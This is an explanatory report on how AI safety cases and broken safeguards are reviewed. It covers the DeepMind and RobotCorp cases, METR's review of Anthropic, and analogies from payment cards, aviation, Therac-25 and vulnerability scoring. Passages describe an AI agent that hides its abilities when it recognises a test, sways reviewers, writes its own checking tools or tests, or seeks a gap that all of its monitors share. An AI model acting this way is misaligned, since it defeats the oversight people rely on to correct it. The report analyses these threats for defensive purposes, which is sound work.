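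Some of the defects the reviewers found made the top claim hard to assess. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" could have meant deployment within DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The case was also missing side-claims, and the reviewers listed about twenty defeaters, roughly half of which DeepMind had already acknowledged.

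One of these attacked DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers' main counterexample was the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. The update got through without anyone hiding anything. The reviewers also cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a bad software release, but that loss falls short of their $1 billion threshold.

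Other defeaters concerned the tests. DeepMind compared the model's stealth with that of very few people, and their results varied widely, which weakened the evidence. The inference from the tests to real use was weaker still. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness depended on whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file. The stealth tests mostly examined the model by itself, whereas a deployed agent also has tools, memory and information from its users. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the specific behaviours tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment.

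These defects make one another worse. DeepMind used the claim about human oversight to argue that a model would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to cause harm. If ordinary oversight is weaker than claimed, a model could cause harm with less stealth. The test threshold would then be too high, and scoring below it would not show that a model is harmless, even if DeepMind ran every test correctly.

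DeepMind could try to fall back on the model's lack of situational awareness, since it had argued that severe harm required both stealth and situational awareness. The reviewers object that a stealthy model without situational awareness could still cause severe harm if a user supplied the information it needed. They therefore recommend that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities. The safety case would then need both sub-claims, which had looked like independent support, and doubt about either would extend to the top-level claim.

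### A trial case for a robotics firm

Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield, who both worked on the DeepMind review, later tried to reuse DeepMind's argument in a different setting. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a trial safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional firm whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. DeepMind's case was of limited use, partly because it relied on oversight inside Google, which a customer does not acquire with the model.

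The top claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm from the agent over three months is less than 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million. Barrett and colleagues divide the 1 in 10,000 equally between harms with and without human malice. They then divide the share without human malice equally between scheming and mistakes, which leaves 1 in 40,000 for scheming. A side-claim is that every possible harm belongs to exactly one branch, so the shares can be added. If some kind of harm belonged to no branch, the total risk could be too high even if every branch met its target.

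The case gives three arguments that scheming won't cause harm through the robots' software. The first, taken from DeepMind, is that the agent lacks the ability to scheme. The second is that physical limits on the robots prevent harm even if their software is faulty. The third is that checks on the agent's code catch harmful changes before they enter the product.

Barrett and colleagues list 18 defeaters, each with a status and a severity. These three show why a severity rating has to refer to a particular part of the case:

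| Doubt | What it attacks | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had shown that oversight works as well on AI agents as on people. | The oversight assumption taken from DeepMind | Superseded | Low for the case as a whole |
| A model could recognise a test and change its behaviour. | The claim that the agent lacks the ability to scheme | Open | High for this leg, inapplicable to the control legs |
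| The safeguards could fail for the same reason. | The side-claim that the code checks are "jointly sufficient" | Open | High |

#### The replaced oversight assumption

Barrett and colleagues withdrew the assumption about oversight because it included no quantity, so no measurement could support or contradict it. They replaced it with a claim that code checks will stop or detect at least a stated share of planted harmful changes. They assume an adversary who writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and knows the whole review process.

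The case proposes five controls. A gate blocks any code that doesn't correspond to an approved requirement or request. Several automated tools check the code in an environment that the agent cannot alter. Another analysis examines all the agent's changes together, in case it has spread an attack over several of them. Two engineers review each safety-relevant change, at first without seeing the agent's explanation. Finally, RobotCorp suspends the agent and quarantines its code if it confirms that the agent is scheming.

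Barrett and colleagues rate the old doubt low because these mechanisms are stricter than the assumption it defeated. That rating is reasonable for the new argument, since a doubt about an assumption can't damage an argument that no longer uses it. But the mechanisms existed only on paper. Every item of evidence for them was marked "to be gathered", and the share of harmful changes they had to catch had not yet been set. A card of the kind Gohar and colleagues propose would have nothing in the space for evidence that the remedy works.

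The low rating therefore applies to the case RobotCorp would have after building the controls and showing that they work. If it deployed the agent before then, it would have given up the old assumption without a tested replacement, and its oversight would be as doubtful as before. Barrett and colleagues, who do not recommend deployment, changed the decision under review from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund further work on the controls, and a low rating makes sense for that decision.

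Replacing an assumption also doesn't change the facts that cast doubt on it. Barrett and colleagues list as "cancelled" the worry that the agent's descriptions of its own changes could sway reviewers, because the new argument doesn't assume that a reviewer can outsmart the agent. Elsewhere in the same case, they record this worry as a defeater of a new control, since a description can still steer a reviewer's attention even if RobotCorp withholds the agent's explanation at first.

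#### The doubt that applies to one leg

If a model can recognise a test and hide its abilities, a poor result doesn't show that it lacks them. This is a serious problem for the inability leg, the claim that the agent can't scheme, because it relies on such tests. The code checks examine what the agent writes, whatever it is capable of, and the physical limits work regardless of who wrote the code. Barrett and colleagues therefore rate the doubt high for the inability leg and inapplicable to the control legs, and they expect to remove the first from future versions.

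The doubt leaves the control legs unaffected only as long as they don't use the same test results. RobotCorp has to decide how capable an adversary its checks should withstand, and it currently assumes a very capable one. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers publish capability tests to help customers decide how capable an adversary to assume. If RobotCorp used those tests to justify planning for a weaker adversary, a model that had hidden its abilities could defeat the checks as well. A reviewer should therefore reconsider an "inapplicable" rating whenever someone adds evidence to the leg it applies to.

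#### The doubt about shared failure

The claim about the code checks holds only if the checks cover every change, have independent blind spots, detect attacks spread over several changes, and lead to an effective response. According to the side-claim for this step, these four properties are "jointly sufficient" as long as each meets its target and none shares a way of failing with another. Barrett and colleagues rate the doubt about this condition as high. For example, RobotCorp might choose several automated tools because they seem different, and later find that they all miss the same attacks, so the set catches no more than a single tool would.

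A broken step can undermine a distant part of the case. RobotCorp's case requires that the agent did not write or modify the tools that check its code. Suppose a reviewer finds that the agent wrote part of one. In the diagram, this requirement is in the branch on harms outside the product, under a claim that the agent has not compromised the evidence for its own safety. The reviewer would never reach the code checks by following only the links upward from there, but Barrett and colleagues recorded a defeater that connects the requirement to those checks. If the agent helps to write the tools, the tools may share blind spots, which undermines the condition that the checks fail independently.

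The damage could stop there. Under the case's rules, a tool that the agent worked on doesn't count towards the required diversity, so the reviewer can disregard it and ask whether enough tools the agent didn't work on checked the same code. If not, the damage spreads to the claim that the checks catch harmful code, and then to the claim about the robots' software as a whole.

That claim now depends on the physical limits, because Barrett and colleagues already consider the inability leg too weak. The limits might prevent injuries, but the case does not yet show that they meet the 1 in 40,000 target on their own. They would also do little about a fault that left the robots safe but stopped a customer's production line, which would count as unacceptable harm if the loss exceeded $10 million. The reviewer therefore could not yet say that the damage stops there.

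### When the argument fails but the conclusion may be true

Even if a broken step undermines the top-level claim of a safety case, that doesn't show the system is dangerous. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against it. *Lessons from External Review* explains that these aim to show only that DeepMind has not justified the strong form of its conclusion, not that severe harm will occur.

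METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, went further and assessed the conclusion separately when it reviewed part of a risk report in 2026. Anthropic had published the report that February, concluding that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's older tests that those tests could no longer rule out its ability to do this automation. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

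METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several weaknesses in this argument. The lowest answer employees could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even if everyone had chosen it, the risk could still have been far above "very low". Anthropic contacted five employees who first gave other answers to clarify what they meant. One never directly answered the question, but Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR treated that miscount as a significant issue in its original review, then dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

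METR also questioned Anthropic's inference that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. It pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research without automating all of it, for instance if models ran every experiment while people chose the overall direction. METR marked itself "uncertain" about whether ruling out full automation was enough.

METR (2026) nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, though it considered the evidence in Anthropic's original report inadequate to establish this. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. But its own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model doing so.

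This agreement is narrower than a general endorsement. Some of METR's evidence appeared only after the model's release, so it can't show that Anthropic had sufficient grounds at the time. The lack of public reports is also limited evidence, since someone who had automated dangerous research might not announce it. METR excluded a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from its conclusion. It disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, although Anthropic removed nothing from it.

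A reviewer can treat a broken rule in the same way. If the damage reaches the top claim, the reviewer should look for evidence outside the original argument. If that evidence supports the claim, the reviewer should add it to the safety case and limit the claim to the systems it covers. Otherwise the authors may acknowledge a problem and keep the conclusion without saying what now supports it. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this complaint in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He says the company's August report concedes versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions.

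## When another safeguard can take the place of the broken one

When someone breaks a safety rule, the people responsible often argue that something else secured the goal anyway. A company that released forty changes without a second review, for example, may say that its automated monitor also read them. Before accepting such an argument, a reviewer should ask whether the other safeguard meets five conditions:

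1. It covers the same hazards. A monitor that only looks for stolen passwords can't replace an engineer who would also notice code that deletes customers' files.
2. It is at least as strong. A monitor that catches 60 harmful changes in 100 can't replace an engineer who catches 95.
3. It was working at the time. The monitor must have read those forty changes before they reached users.
4. It has its own evidence. A year without incidents doesn't show that the monitor works if engineers also reviewed every change that year, because the engineers may have caught everything.
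5. It doesn't depend on the broken requirement. If the monitor only scans a change after a second engineer approves it, skipping the approval also skips the scan.

The strength condition is stricter than the deletion test, which only requires the remaining safeguards to secure the property. A monitor weaker than the engineer may still meet the company's target. The company can then say that its users were safe, but not that the monitor replaced the review, because users had less protection than planned.

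### Compensating controls for payment cards

The payment card industry has written similar conditions into its rules. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, sets security requirements for businesses that handle card payments. A business that can't meet a requirement as written because of a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint may use a compensating control, a different safeguard that serves the same purpose. In *All About INFI*, a set of slides from the Council, O'Connor and Bloomfield say that pleasing customers isn't a constraint and that poor planning isn't a valid reason.

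A compensating control must match the intent and rigour of the original requirement and give a similar level of defence. It must also deal with any extra risk from not following the original, and go "above and beyond" the standard's other requirements.

The standard illustrates that last criterion with administrators' passwords, which a business must encrypt before sending them over a network. A business that can't encrypt them might point out that its passwords are complex and that it locks out intruders. The standard rejects these measures as a substitute because they make a password harder to guess but don't stop an eavesdropper from reading it. It also requires them already, so they add nothing to make up for the missing encryption.

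By the same reasoning, a company that required both a monitor and a second review can't count the monitor as a substitute for a missing review. The monitor may have kept users safe, but the company was already relying on it.

The standard also gives an example of an adequate substitute safeguard. If a vendor hasn't yet fixed a software flaw that attackers can reach over the network, a business could isolate the part of its network that runs the software, allow connections only from devices that need them, and monitor all traffic to that part.

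For each compensating control, the business fills in a worksheet stating the constraint, the new control, the objective of the original requirement, the objective the new control meets, and any added risk. The business also explains how it tested the control and will maintain it. An outside assessor must then re-evaluate the control at every annual assessment. The Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, from June 2026, adds that the documents should make sense without unwritten context, and that an assessor who helped design a control cannot assess it.

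A compensating control can't make up for a requirement that a business missed in the past, such as a task it should have done two quarters ago. This rule makes sense for deciding whether the business complied, since nothing it does now can change that. A reviewer who wants to know whether cardholders' data stayed safe can still consider a safeguard that was already running at the time, but the missed requirement still counts as a violation even if the data were safe.

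PCI DSS also has a "customized approach" for businesses that could meet a requirement as written but choose to meet its objective another way. They have to analyse the risk, test their own controls and keep evidence that the controls work. They can't use this approach for some requirements, including one for a six-monthly review of access rights.

### Equivalent levels of safety in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes a similar decision when an aircraft design doesn't literally comply with a safety standard. It can find that the design has an "equivalent level of safety" if other features compensate. The FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014), which is still in force, sets out the process.

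The manufacturer requests the finding and supplies the data. An FAA certification office records both sides' positions and drafts a memorandum, which a separate FAA directorate must approve before the agency approves the design. The memorandum must explain why the manufacturer needs the finding, list the regulations concerned and describe the features that don't comply. It must also describe the compensating design changes, limits on use or required equipment, and explain how these provide the safety that the regulation was meant to ensure. It ends with the certification office's recommendation.

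The FAA publishes the memorandum partly to record what operators must maintain to keep the aircraft airworthy. Once a feature replaces a required one, safety depends on it, and a later engineer who doesn't know this might remove it.

The rules for space launches set a higher burden of proof. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Equivalent level of safety* (2020), an applicant must show "clearly and convincingly" that an alternative is equally safe. The applicant can propose another way to protect people, but the regulation doesn't allow alternatives to certain safety criteria, including the basic limits on risk to the public.

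| Condition | Payment-card standard | FAA finding |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the same hazards | The control meets the original's intent and offsets the risk it addressed. | The memorandum explains how the design provides the safety the regulation intended. |
| Is at least as strong | The control has the same rigour and a similar level of defence. | The level of safety is equivalent. |
| Was working at the time | The control works now and in the future, and can't excuse a past lapse. | The FAA approves the finding before it approves the design. |
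| Has its own evidence | The business tests the control, and an assessor validates it. | The manufacturer supplies the data. |
| Doesn't depend on the broken requirement | No explicit criterion | No explicit item in the memorandum |

Both lists are weak on the last row, because neither directly covers whether the replacement could fail together with the safeguard it replaces. An assessor might still notice a dependency, since PCI DSS warns that a control's effectiveness depends on the controls around it.

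### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between 1985 and 1987. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had relied on software for protection that hardware also provided in an earlier machine, the Therac-20.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes two fatal overdoses at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. On 21 March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-rays when the patient needed electrons, then quickly corrected the mistake. The screen showed "beam ready", so she started the treatment. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units she had requested. It often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed. The prescription was for 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that the patient had received between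 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later. On 11 April the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died three weeks later.

Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, found that the fault depended on how fast the operator typed. One part of the software set the beam's strength and other properties, while another moved a turntable to suit the type of treatment. If the operator corrected the mode at the wrong moment, the turntable moved to the electron position but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The software apparently had no check that the two matched.

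The Therac-20 had the same bug. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, fuses and circuit breakers tripped whenever a new class started using the machine, sometimes three times a week, and then stopped for months. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing a prescription were triggering the bug. It couldn't hurt anyone there because the Therac-20's separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

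Preventing this hazard therefore required correct software on the Therac-25 but not on the Therac-20. Leveson writes in *Safeware* that AECL decided not to duplicate all the existing hardware interlocks on the new machine. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that some Therac-20 software was also in the Therac-25. Even if he had known, a good record on the Therac-20 would have been evidence for the software and the circuits together, not for the software alone.

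AECL had little separate evidence that the software was safe. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, it assigned the same failure rate, 1 in 10,000 per hour, to every kind of software event, and justified this by the software's past performance. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, it modified the machines and announced that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000.

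That claim made the next accident harder to recognise. In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn after treatment. The medical physicist there later wrote that the staff hadn't believed it was an overdose because of the new safety devices and AECL's figure. In February AECL told the hospital that no malfunction could have caused the injury. The first Tyler overdose happened less than a month later. The Yakima hospital didn't conclude that the machine had caused the burn until after a second overdose there in 1987.

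Other protections at Tyler failed too. The operator could see and hear the patient only through a video display and an intercom, but on 21 March the display was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The machine's dose reading was also misleading, probably because the overdose had saturated the sensors. The sensors and the software were nominally separate safeguards, but the software fault created conditions in which the sensors couldn't read accurately.

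### How shared failures change the odds

A single event or flaw can disable several safeguards that look separate, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Ariane 5's backup reference system shut down for the same reason as the main one, and cold weather undermined both seals in the space shuttle Challenger's booster joint.

Suppose two safeguards each fail 1 time in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables both. This shared cause makes both fail 1 time in 1,000. Each safeguard also fails from a separate cause 9 times in 1,000, and these failures coincide about 81 times in a million. In total, both fail about 1,081 times in a million, or about 1 time in 900.

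In general, if each safeguard fails with probability p and a share β of those failures is common to both, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 1 in 100, even a small share has a large effect:

| Share of failures in common | How often both fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 time in 10,000 |
| 1% | about 1 time in 5,000 |
| 10% | about 1 time in 900 |
| 50% | about 1 time in 200 |
| All | 1 time in 100 |

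If a tenth of failures are shared, a company that assumes its safeguards fail independently will overestimate its protection by a factor of eleven. Improving each safeguard separately won't help much. If engineers eliminate nine-tenths of the failures that aren't shared, the pair still fails about 1 time in 1,000, because the shared cause remains. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness gives almost the same result. Halving the shared failures lowers the rate further, to about 1 in 1,700.

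### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, different people write the same program, and a computer runs several of these versions and goes with the majority, so a mistake in one version shouldn't matter. Software engineers once hoped that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

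Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all used the same specification but weren't allowed to discuss the work with one another. After each version had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all of them on the same million random inputs and checked the answers against a program that had already gone through several million tests.

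Six of the versions never failed, and the worst succeeded on more than 99% of tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected if their failures had been independent. Eight versions failed at once on two of the tests.

Some of the programmers had misunderstood the same piece of geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do, depending on which point is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot about 180 degrees. A shared teacher or classroom doesn't explain the pattern, since the common faults appeared in versions from both universities. Even the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several mistakes that others also made.

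Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA and the leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. They said the problem was too small, the testing was inadequate, and the programmers had followed a casual process. Avizienis conjectured that a more rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults. In a UCLA study, six teams had removed 82 faults before their programs were accepted, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

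In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson objected that the UCLA study had counted identical faults instead of joint failures. The two can differ a great deal. In their own experiment, four programmers had wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, but that shared mistake made versions fail together on only eight tests. Other versions failed together because of faults that seemed unrelated. Knight and Leveson also cited a NASA study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's, in which failures again weren't independent.

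Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on independence because their critics hadn't tested it. A better process might still reduce joint failures. Knight and Leveson also limited their conclusion to the program they had studied, which was small and written by students.

In the experiment, voting among versions reduced failures, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. A single version failed on average 7 times in 10,000 tests, and a group of three that voted failed 4 times in 100,000, about 17 times less often. Given the individual failure rates, groups of three with independent failures would have failed only about once in a million tests.

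Getting more than a rough estimate is hard when the target is very strict. Critical systems on airliners, for example, may fail no more than once in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming failures are independent at such low rates, and that subjective arguments aren't strong enough to replace experiments.

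### When one AI model checks another

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have started experimenting with many programs written to the same specification. Companies can also have one model check code that another wrote. In both cases, the benefit depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

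Suppose a coding model makes a serious mistake in 1 task out of 100, and a checking model misses 1 in 100 of the mistakes that engineers plant to test it. The checker may well miss a larger share of the coding model's own mistakes, because those are the ones the coding model failed to catch, and a similar model could fail to catch them too. If the checker also didn't account for the 180-degree case, for example, it would approve code that left it out. If it misses 1 in 10 of the coding model's mistakes, 1 task in 1,000 will end in an undetected mistake, rather than the 1 in 10,000 that multiplying the first two figures would give.

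A company should therefore test the checker on mistakes that the coding model has actually made. Measuring the checker's and a human reviewer's failure rates separately would not reveal whether they miss the same changes. To find out, the company can show both the same 1,000 harmful changes without letting either see the other's verdict. Suppose the checker misses 20 and the reviewer misses 50. If their misses were independent, about one change would get past both. If ten get past both, the reviewer misses half of what the checker misses.

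Safeguards can also fail together because of the way a company runs them. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) study a typical AI developer that uses a coding agent internally. They use a method for finding ways that ordinary variation in people's and machines' work could add up to an accident, even if nothing breaks.

In their model, the same policies set the agent's permissions, the review requirements and the monitor's alert thresholds. Each safeguard may loosen for a sensible reason. Staff grant exceptions to the permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review requirements unchanged while the number of changes grows. Pressure to be productive and alert fatigue affect all the safeguards, so they tend to weaken together. Problems that one of them used to catch can then get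 past all of them.

Carlucci and colleagues describe three other ways to lose independence:

- A company upgrades its coding model overnight but leaves its monitor calibrated to the old one.
- The agent writes more and more of the tests and documentation that people use to judge its work, so any bias it has becomes part of the standard.
- The agent's explanation of a change sways the reviewer, even a careful one with plenty of time.

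They also point out that some developers' monitors only examine an agent's work after its session has ended. A warning may therefore arrive when the change is already in the company's software. To excuse a missed review, the company would need to show that the monitor had examined each change in time to stop it, and a log showing that the monitor was on that week wouldn't be enough.

Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they can't say how often any of this happens or how badly it weakens the safeguards. Their patterns are best used as a checklist. They also assume that the agent isn't trying to get around the safeguards. An agent that did try could look for a gap that all the safeguards share.

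### What a redundant requirement is worth

Even when the other safeguard meets all five conditions, relying on it alone can greatly reduce the safety margin. Suppose a company's agent makes 20,000 changes a year, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The monitor and the second engineer each miss 1 harmful change in 100, and a tenth of each one's misses come from a weakness they share. With both in place, a harmful change reaches users about once every 46 years. With only the monitor, it happens about once every five years.

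A short lapse adds much less risk. For forty changes without a second review, the chance that a harmful one reaches users is about 1 in 2,500, compared with 1 in 23,000 if the company had followed the rule. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that the monitor kept users safe that week. That wouldn't justify dropping the second review for good, because the small extra risk would apply to every change and the company would have no protection whenever the monitor was down.

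A second safeguard also helps find faults in the first. Knight and Leveson mention that the Airbus A310 used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if two programs gave different results. Similarly, when an engineer finds a harmful change that the monitor missed, the company learns about a gap in the monitor. If nobody does this second review, the company may only discover the gap when a user gets hurt.

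A Chicago school's Therac-20 had been blowing fuses ever since the school acquired it. Each blown fuse was a sign of the software fault, but nobody recognised this until after the deaths in Tyler. The Therac-25 had no such protective circuits, so hospitals that used it had one less way to discover the fault before it injured someone.

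## Rating a violation by the harm it makes possible

Once a reviewer knows which safeguards were still working, they have to decide how serious a violation was and how soon to fix it. Computer security teams routinely make this kind of decision, because automated scanners report more flaws than a team can repair at once. Many of those flaws couldn't hurt the organisation that has them, so security teams rate how severe a flaw could be in general separately from how much it matters in their own systems.

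One example is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j that became public in December 2021. Log4j is a free component that many Java programs use to keep logs. Attackers could take control of a computer by getting a vulnerable program to log text they had written.

### Scoring a flaw with CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. Its publisher is FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) sorts the measurements into groups, three of which determine the score:

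- Base metrics describe the flaw itself, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network or needs an account.
- Threat metrics describe what attackers are doing with it at the moment.
- Environmental metrics describe the system of the organisation that has the flaw.

Log4Shell gets the maximum base score of 10.0. The security writer anpa1200 lists the values behind that score in *v3.1 vs v4.0*: an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, without an account or any action by a user, and can seriously damage both the vulnerable system and others connected to it.

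Suppose a company uses Log4j only on a server that its firewall isolates from the internet. The company's analyst can change the attack route from "network" to "adjacent", which means an attacker must already be on a neighbouring network. The new value overrides the base value and lowers the score.

If an analyst leaves the threat and environmental metrics blank, CVSS calculates the score from pessimistic defaults, such as the assumption that attackers are already using the flaw. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns that the base score measures severity, not risk, and that nobody should use it alone. Many organisations still use it alone, which Christopher Turner, a senior adviser to the US government's vulnerability database, calls "simply incorrect" in README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed*.

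A skipped review of an AI agent's code likewise has a base severity, which is the same at every company, and an environmental severity, which is lower where an effective monitor also reads the changes.

### Choosing a response with SSVC

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a number. In its guide to the method, CISA (2022), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, has analysts answer four questions:

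- Are attackers already using the flaw, or has someone published a way to do so?
- Could an attacker reliably automate the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the vulnerable software?
- How much would an attack affect the organisation's essential work and people's well-being?

A decision tree turns the answers into one of four responses. "Track" means fixing the flaw during normal updates, and "Track*" means doing the same while watching it more closely. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner. "Act" means also involving the organisation's leaders and fixing the flaw as soon as possible.

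Attackers are using Log4Shell, can automate the attack and can gain total control. The decision therefore depends on the last question, which is how much the attack would affect essential work and well-being. It is Attend if the effect would be low and Act if it would be medium or high. Before anyone had attacked the flaw or published a method, the same tree would have given Track for low or medium effects and Attend for high ones. CISA therefore advises analysts to date their answer about attacks.

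Analysts can't answer "unknown" and have to choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events. This requires reliable historical evidence. Developers of AI systems often have little of it, so their answers could be guesses. Analysts also record whether a fix is available and how hard it is to install, but neither changes the priority decision.

### Showing that a flaw does no harm with VEX

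Sometimes a product contains a flawed component but attackers can't exploit it. A supplier can tell its customers so in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) document, which states whether a flaw affects a product. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) gives five justifications for the status "not affected". Each has a counterpart for broken safety rules:

| Justification | Example in software | Similar case for an AI developer |
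|---|---|---|
| The component is absent. | The product contains no Java, so it can't contain Log4j. | A team skipped the rules for AI-written code, but it doesn't use an AI agent. |
| The vulnerable code is absent. | The supplier removed the flawed part of Log4j before shipping. | A team copied a training script that grades the model's reasoning, but deleted the grading step. |
| The vulnerable code never runs. | The product uses the encryption library OpenSSL only for random numbers, so it never runs the code with the Heartbleed flaw. | The grading step is still in the script, but no training run used it. |
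| An attacker can't control the vulnerable code. | The network ports that an attacker would need are closed, and users can't open them. | Changes skipped review, but the agent could only choose between texts that staff had already approved. |
| Built-in protection blocks the attack. | The ports are open, but the device has a firewall that users can't change. | Changes skipped review, but a monitor that nobody could switch off blocked harmful ones. |

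Log4Shell can have a base score of 10 and still not affect a particular product. In CISA's *VEX Use Cases* (2022), an imaginary company declares one version of its product unaffected because it removed the vulnerable code before shipping.

The claim that "the code never runs" covers every way the program might behave. CISA warns suppliers not to assume that a program will follow a single path, since an attacker may be able to divert it. Unneeded code can also run without an attacker, as Ariane 5's alignment function did after lift-off. A team that says it never used a grading step should check the records of its training runs, because the script's default settings don't show what happened in each run.

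The justification based on built-in protection is stricter than the usual tests for a compensating control. Attackers must not be able to bypass the protection, users must not be able to disable it, and it must completely prevent exploitation by known methods. A monitor that catches 98% of harmful changes would fail this test. The company could still argue that the monitor made a skipped review less severe, but not that skipping it had no effect.

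A justification can also stop being true. The documentation for DevGuard, a tool for managing these statements, recommends recording where a protection is, because the justification "silently becomes false" if someone later removes the protection. It also recommends working through the five justifications in order, since the earlier ones are stronger and easier to check. For example, confirming that a product contains no Java is easier than confirming that a firewall blocks every attack.

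### Rules that count even when breaking them does little harm

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. Their developers often name invariants, such as that customers' balances never add up to more than the contract holds. Independent auditors look for ways to break the code. They earn more for serious findings, so the definition of "serious" affects their pay.

Immunefi, which runs bug bounty programmes, rates smart-contract flaws, including broken invariants, mainly by the financial harm they could cause. Theft of users' funds is critical, while a contract's failure to deliver promised returns is low severity if no value is lost.

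Sherlock, which runs auditing contests, has given more weight to the project's own promises. Under the contest rules it used in 2024, a project could state in its README how its code was supposed to behave. If the code broke one of these statements, that counted as a medium-severity issue even if the impact was low or unknown, though a high rating still required a serious loss. For example, if the README said that an administrator could call a function only once but the code allowed two calls, an auditor could report a valid medium issue.

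One argument for Sherlock's approach is that auditors can't always see who relies on a property. Another company may have built software that works only if the administrator can make a single call. Declaring the property in advance also makes it harder for the project to dismiss a violation as unimportant later. But a project can list trivial properties, and readers then learn little about the danger from a medium rating. An AI developer could record that a violation broke a declared rule and rate the possible harm separately.

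### Colour bands for nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rates many of its inspection findings by how much they increased the risk of an accident, even if no accident happened. In its significance determination process, analysts estimate how much a deficiency added to the yearly probability of damage to the reactor's core. The result determines a colour:

| Colour | Added probability of core damage per year |
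|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

The rating depends on how long a deficiency lasts as well as on its effect. Suppose a broken pump raises the probability of core damage by 6 in 100,000 per year for as long as it stays broken. If engineers find and repair it after three days, it adds about 1 in 2 million to that probability, which is green. After thirty days it adds about 1 in 200,000, which is white, and after a full year it adds 6 in 100,000, which is yellow.

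At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. The lining held, but the NRC still rated the finding red, its most serious rating.

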